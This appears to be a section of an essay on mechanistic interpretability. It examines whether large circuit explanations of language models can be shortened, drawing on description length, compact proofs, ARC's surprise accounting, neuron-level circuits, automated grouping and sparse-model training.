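Other researchers are using language models, rather than people, to interpret circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models explain 84 partly artificial circuits. They found that checking the explanations reliably was still the main obstacle.

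An experiment could test the effect of size by giving people the same attribution graph at different levels of pruning, such as the four versions of the acronym graph with 27 to 236 nodes. After an hour with the usual software, participants would predict what the model does when someone suppresses a supernode or changes a word in the prompt. Researchers can run these interventions to check the predictions.

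The experiment should measure accuracy, time and confidence, since people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Participants could answer half of the questions with the screen off, to separate what they understand from what they can only look up. A few false labels would test whether they notice errors. The experiment would also need a group that sees no graph, because people can guess a lot about a language model from ordinary experience. Another group would see only the published diagram. If that group did as well as people who saw more nodes, the extra nodes would not be helping.

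### From ten lines to hundreds of nodes

Researchers who read attribution graphs have big advantages over the people in these experiments, who were mostly online workers with a short tutorial and about a minute per question. Researchers can spend hours on one graph, they know patterns that recur across models, and they use software to search and add. The eight-coefficient result may therefore apply poorly to them, since much of the difficulty was probably mental arithmetic.

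In other ways the experiments were easier, because the rules were correct by design and used everyday words, while the labels in a graph can be wrong. The reading times also don't carry over well to graphs, because neither experiment with rules went beyond ten lines.

The limit on related variables seems the most likely to apply to circuit explanations, because Halford and colleagues found it in trained people who had all the information in view. Software could calculate the joint effect of five components, but the reader might still not understand why they produce it.

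How often a circuit demands this is something researchers can measure. If $F(C \setminus a)$ is again a circuit's score with component $a$ disabled, two components interact to the extent that

$$F(C \setminus \{a, b\}) - F(C \setminus a) - F(C \setminus b) + F(C)$$

differs from zero. If it is close to zero for most pairs, and the corresponding sums for larger groups are too, a reader can consider the components one at a time, and hundreds of them might be manageable. If groups of five or more often interact strongly, even a small circuit could be too much to grasp at once.

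## Can a large circuit explanation be shortened without losing what it explains?

Premise 3 of the argument from size is that some circuit explanations are too large to grasp. Whether this is true depends on how far researchers can shorten them. To judge whether a particular shortening succeeds, we need a way to measure what it loses.

### Counting the corrections

One way to do this is to measure the description length of a behaviour. Let $L(E)$ be the length of an explanation $E$ in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Let $L(D \mid E)$ be the length of the corrections someone needs, on top of the explanation, to recover the behaviour $D$ exactly. The total is

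$$L(E) + L(D \mid E).$$

By this measure, the best explanation has the smallest total length, counting both the explanation and its corrections. A very short explanation needs many corrections, while a complete record of the behaviour needs none but is very long.

GPT-2 small chooses between two names, such as Mary and John, in each of Wang and colleagues' 100,000 sentences, so recording its choices one by one takes 100,000 bits. The three-step summary takes under 1,000 bits and predicts all but about 700 of the choices. Listing those exceptions takes about 6,000 bits, which brings the total to about 7,000.

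The total also depends on what we count as the behaviour. If $D$ includes the activity of every attention head, the three steps need an enormous number of corrections, because they don't describe the heads.

The measure also treats all corrections alike. Zhang and colleagues added 63 components to the circuit to reproduce more of the model's mistakes. On 100,000 sentences, this would remove about 430 corrections. But agreement on the correct answers fell by up to half a percentage point, which could add almost 500. So the longer explanation might not reduce the total, even though it is much better for someone who wants to know why the model makes mistakes.

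### Proving how accurate a small transformer is

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses mathematical proofs to study this trade-off. The researchers trained a tiny transformer, with one layer, one attention head and no neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. (They call the task max-of-K, and here K is 4.) They trained it from 151 random starting points, and the resulting models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

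The models all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention increases by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. Given 12, 50, 30, 49, it puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so 50 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

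Gross and colleagues used this understanding to prove that each model's accuracy is at least some number $b$. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to any model of this type, never gives a result above the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one model. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record, and leave out the argument because it is far shorter.

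There are two extreme proofs. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences and gives its exact accuracy. The trivial proof does no calculation and concludes that the accuracy is at least zero. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 0.9992 | 1.1 billion |
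| Cubic | 34 million | 0.953 | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 0.702 | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without one trick | 2 million | 0.349 | 8,000 |
| Trivial | none | 0 | |

The last column gives their measure of understanding. It counts the free parameters that someone would still have to fill in by observation if they knew only the structure the proof assumes. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so they would have to observe the score of each of the 64 possible outputs on every sequence. Shorter proofs generally left fewer parameters to fill in.

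### How understanding shortens the proof

The cubic proof is named for the number of cases it checks, roughly 64 cubed. It covers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. These are enough because the head averages what it copies, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't distort its output more than the worst of them repeated. For example, if the model is right on [12, 50, 12, 49], [30, 50, 30, 49], and a few similar sequences, it must also be right on [12, 50, 30, 49]. This makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

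The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking even these combinations. The head's attention depends on how large a number is and hardly at all on which number comes last, so the proofs can treat many cases together, but they have to assume the worst case within each group.

One trick recovers some of the loss. Suppose we want the smallest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, but there are too many combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$ to try them all. We could find the minimum of $f$ and the minimum of $g$ separately and add them. But the two minima may occur at different values of $y$, and $f$ and $g$ have to use the same $y$. For example, if $f$ is 0 when $y$ is 1 and 10 when $y$ is 2, and $g$ is the reverse, the sum is always 10, but the separate minima add up to 0.

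If $g$ depends mostly on $y$, we can do better by moving its average over $z$, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first term:

$$\min_{x,y}\bigl(f(x,y) + \bar g(y)\bigr) + \min_{y,z}\bigl(g(y,z) - \bar g(y)\bigr).$$

In the example, this gives 10, the right answer. In the proofs, the same trick doubled the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 for about the same number of operations. Using it well requires knowing which parts of the model vary with which numbers, so here understanding improves accuracy without adding length.

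The parts that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten were mostly parts they didn't understand. For instance, they knew that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do this, so they had to multiply out the weights in the proof.

These results support the idea that understanding lets people compress. They are less encouraging about human readers, because even the sub-cubic calculation has 2 million operations. The shorter proofs also have a longer general argument, which is the part a person reads. It is easy to see why testing every sequence gives the right accuracy, but justifying the sub-cubic proofs takes several tricks and a long appendix. Gross and colleagues also concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the model.

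### Small errors that add up

The shorter proofs lose accuracy partly because of how small errors combine. The head's attention to every possible pair of numbers fits in a 64-by-64 table. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the table. Replacing the table with this pattern alone changes little.

The table is a product of several matrices of weights, so Gross and colleagues tried to save more work by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. This allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

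A hundred errors of 0.1 with random signs usually add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. Ruling out the worst case requires explaining why the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this often has no short explanation that a person could understand.

Pruned attribution graphs have the same problem. Pruning removes edges that each have little effect, but a reader who sees only the remaining edges can't tell whether the effects of the removed ones would cancel out or add up on another prompt.

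### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, thinks proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour. It is also often very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although most people would guess so.

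ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that whatever nobody has explained is random, and revising the conclusion if someone finds more structure. The quality of such an explanation is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who accepts the explanation. Both are in bits, and a lower total is better. The total is very close to description length, except that it uses a probability for what remains unexplained instead of a list of corrections.

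ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on-or-off inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs and feed into a final OR gate. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If an explanation assigns probability $p$ to TRUE for each combination, the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2 (1/p)$ bits.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
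|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, not AND | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise that the circuit always outputs TRUE. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the OR gate's inputs is always TRUE, and therefore so is its output.

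In the third row, describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but it makes the final explanation possible. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the remaining gates were random. So failing to find a shorter explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

ARC could be sure that 23 bits was about the minimum because its researcher had built the circuit and knew which choices were random. Nobody knows this about a trained network, and no general procedure can confirm that a description is the shortest possible.

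For the max-of-K model, a heuristic explanation from ARC gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but the estimates come with no guarantee. If someone treats part of the model as random and that part contains a mechanism for rare inputs, the estimate will leave it out.

### Using neurons after all

Features are easier to label than neurons, but counting the nodes in a feature graph leaves out the transcoder that defines the features. A graph with 200 features is short only for someone who already has that transcoder. Neurons are already part of the model, so circuits made of them need neither a transcoder nor error nodes.

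In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits. Earlier researchers had compared features with the output of a whole layer of neurons. Using the activation of each neuron instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference in size.

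Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, with sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness. Describing how neurons combine took much more detail. Starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges, or connections between neurons, to get a faithfulness score above 80%.

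They also repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their software found 257 influential neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the boxes in Lindsey and colleagues' diagram, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", even though the model and the units were different. Changing the activity of each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role.

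Changing the activity of one particular neuron alone could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions, so part of the mechanism is compact. But the 23 neurons are the ones that were easiest to describe, and the other 234 also influenced the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

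### Letting software group and label the parts

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping that researchers had done by hand. It works as follows:

1. Trace the influential neurons for each prompt in a set.
2. Give each neuron an input profile, which records how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation, and an output profile, which records how much it raised or lowered the score of each likely next token.
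3. For each pair of neurons, measure the similarity $a$ of their input profiles and the similarity $b$ of their output profiles, counting negative similarities as zero. Combine them as $\frac{2ab}{a+b}$ and average over the prompts.
4. Use a standard clustering method, spectral clustering, to sort the neurons into groups. A researcher chooses the number of groups.
5. Have a language model write several labels for each group. A second model predicts the group's profile from each label, and the label with the best predictions wins.

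The formula in step 3 gives two neurons a high combined similarity only if they are similar in both respects. If they respond to almost the same words ($a = 0.9$) but have quite different effects ($b = 0.1$), their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. As a result, almost no group mixed neurons with opposite effects on the output. Simpler methods produced such mixtures in 10% to 22% of pairs.

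However, the groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, was only 0.19 out of a maximum of 1. So replacing a neuron with its group's label loses some of what distinguishes it.

To test the labels, Arora and colleagues asked a human expert and a language model to describe eight groups that researchers had put together by hand. The scores are correlations between the predicted and actual profiles.

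| Mean score for labels describing | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group does to the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, because it got 20 attempts at each label and kept the one that scored best. A model also did the grading, so we can't conclude from the result which labels would help a person more. But the labels are clearly good enough to make grouping by hand much less of a bottleneck.

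The groups are also useful for finding causes. Llama sometimes gives harmful medical advice in response to a prompt about leftover pills, in which the user complains about "ridiculous" advice. It did so in 28% of trials. Switching off one group of 13 neurons raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of another group, which responds to the word "ridiculous", raised it to 90%. A researcher could find both by looking through 20 labelled groups instead of hundreds of neurons. (Many of the answers also became incoherent, up to 21% of them in the first case.)

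Patel and colleagues use a simpler method that relies only on descriptions of the features, without the profiles. A language model reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups, assigns the remaining features to them in batches, and then merges or drops groups. This costs about 60 cents for a graph with 585 features. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

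It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about, so shortening lost the explanation. A label such as "numbers" may be true of every feature in a group, but to understand how a model adds 36 and 59, a reader needs to know which features respond to a 6 plus a 9.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the network so there is less to explain. Gao and colleagues did this with the weight-sparse models in which they found the circuit for closing quotation marks. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, which is why the circuits are much smaller than in ordinary models.

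Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

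Even in these models, a small diagram can leave out a lot. The components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The diagram of the bracket-counting circuit shows seven nodes and four edges, but the circuit's main components have 283 edges. The diagram also omits 59 attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. A researcher who didn't already know which task to look for would have trouble finding the circuit among all these edges. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

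A short explanation of a sparse model also doesn't explain the ordinary model that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but two simple tasks in a four-layer model are not much evidence that the two networks work alike.

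Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished model instead. They add a gate to every connection through which an attention head could move information between two tokens, and continue training the model to solve

$$\min \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau,$$

where $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$ and $\tau$ is the highest prediction error they will accept. Training closes more gates as long as the model's predictions stay good enough.

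GPT-2's prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50, with just 0.22% of its attention connections open. The error of OLMo-7B, a much larger model, rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 with 0.44% open. Draye and colleagues needed nine attention heads instead of 61 to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter when copying a sequence. Across several tasks, including indirect object identification, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

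The method also helps with attribution graphs, which normally leave attention patterns unexplained. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original GPT-2.

If a model can do nearly as well with so few connections, the original circuits were larger than the tasks required. But retraining may have replaced the original mechanism instead of uncovering it, since GPT-2 small can complete the sentences about Mary and John using many different circuits. The method also simplifies attention but not the neurons. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

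### Behaviour with no short explanation

None of these methods can help if a behaviour has no short description. Most long lists of yes-or-no answers don't have one, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long lists. Fewer than one in 500 of these lists can be shortened by even 10 bits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a similar argument against the whole field. They doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-scale model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend studying AI from the top down, as scientists often do with other complex systems, instead of tracing every part.

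This argument is stronger for a whole network than for one behaviour. At 32 bits per weight, GPT-2 small takes up about 4 billion bits, yet about 7,000 bits are enough to describe its choices between the two names. The size of a network limits how much it could contain, but doesn't determine how long the explanation of any one behaviour has to be. But a model does a very large number of things, and even short explanations of each could add up to far more than anyone could learn.

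Memorised facts are the clearest example of behaviour that resists compression. Suppose a model knows which of three sports each of 1,000 athletes plays. If the names give no clue to the sport, listing the answers takes about 1,585 bits, and no rule can do it in fewer. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer this kind of recall. They found that early layers combine the parts of an athlete's name, neurons in the following layers turn the name into a signal for the sport, and attention heads later read that signal. They couldn't explain how the neurons look up the sport, and suggested that pure memorisation may not have meaningful intermediate steps.

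Even here, a short explanation covers part of the behaviour. "The model looks the name up" explains how it produces an answer, but not why a particular name leads to basketball. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation when no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A person who reads the table learns what the model will answer for each name, but the only explanation for the entries is that the training text contained them.

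Arithmetic is a less extreme case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models add using many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, rather than a single general method like the one children learn at school. Together, these neurons give the right answer the most support. The full list of these heuristics is long, but they fall into a few types that a person can learn. The school method would explain the right answers much more briefly, but it isn't how the model gets them.

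Both studies used older models and tools, and people have since traced arithmetic in more detail. The failure on factual recall could also resemble the third row of ARC's table, where no one has yet noticed the pattern that makes everything simple. A later simplification seems less likely for facts than for skills, because we already know the facts themselves have little pattern.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

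People who expect networks to have a simpler structure can cite results on sparsity. Draye and colleagues think that ordinary training gives models no incentive to use simple algorithms, so large circuits may be an accident of training. Arora and colleagues add that newer designs already push models towards sparsity, for example by sending each token through only a few of many separate groups of neurons. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that the same circuit patterns recur in sparse and ordinary models of different sizes. If they do, researchers could learn the patterns in small models and recognise them in large ones, which would leave much less to read.

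But Gao and colleagues also expect that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models. They allow that such models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Leo Gao, the first author, nevertheless thinks researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. He defended this goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), shortly after Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) why they had moved away from it. Nanda's team now starts from specific safety problems, tries the simplest method that might work, and measures progress on tasks that stand in for the real problem. Gao argues that an understanding of the mechanism is more likely to hold up in new situations than a method that merely works on today's models, and he regards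 the sparse circuits as evidence of progress.

Nanda's approach doesn't require networks to have short explanations, because researchers can use a partial explanation, or none, if that is enough to solve their problem. Gao's approach does require short explanations, at least if people are to understand the results themselves. Researchers could test how realistic that requirement is by measuring how circuit size grows as models become more capable, with the task and the standard of faithfulness held fixed. If circuits for the same task stay small, or grow mainly by repeating familiar patterns, complete explanations might remain readable. So far, sparse models are too small to show how circuits grow at the scale of the systems people use.
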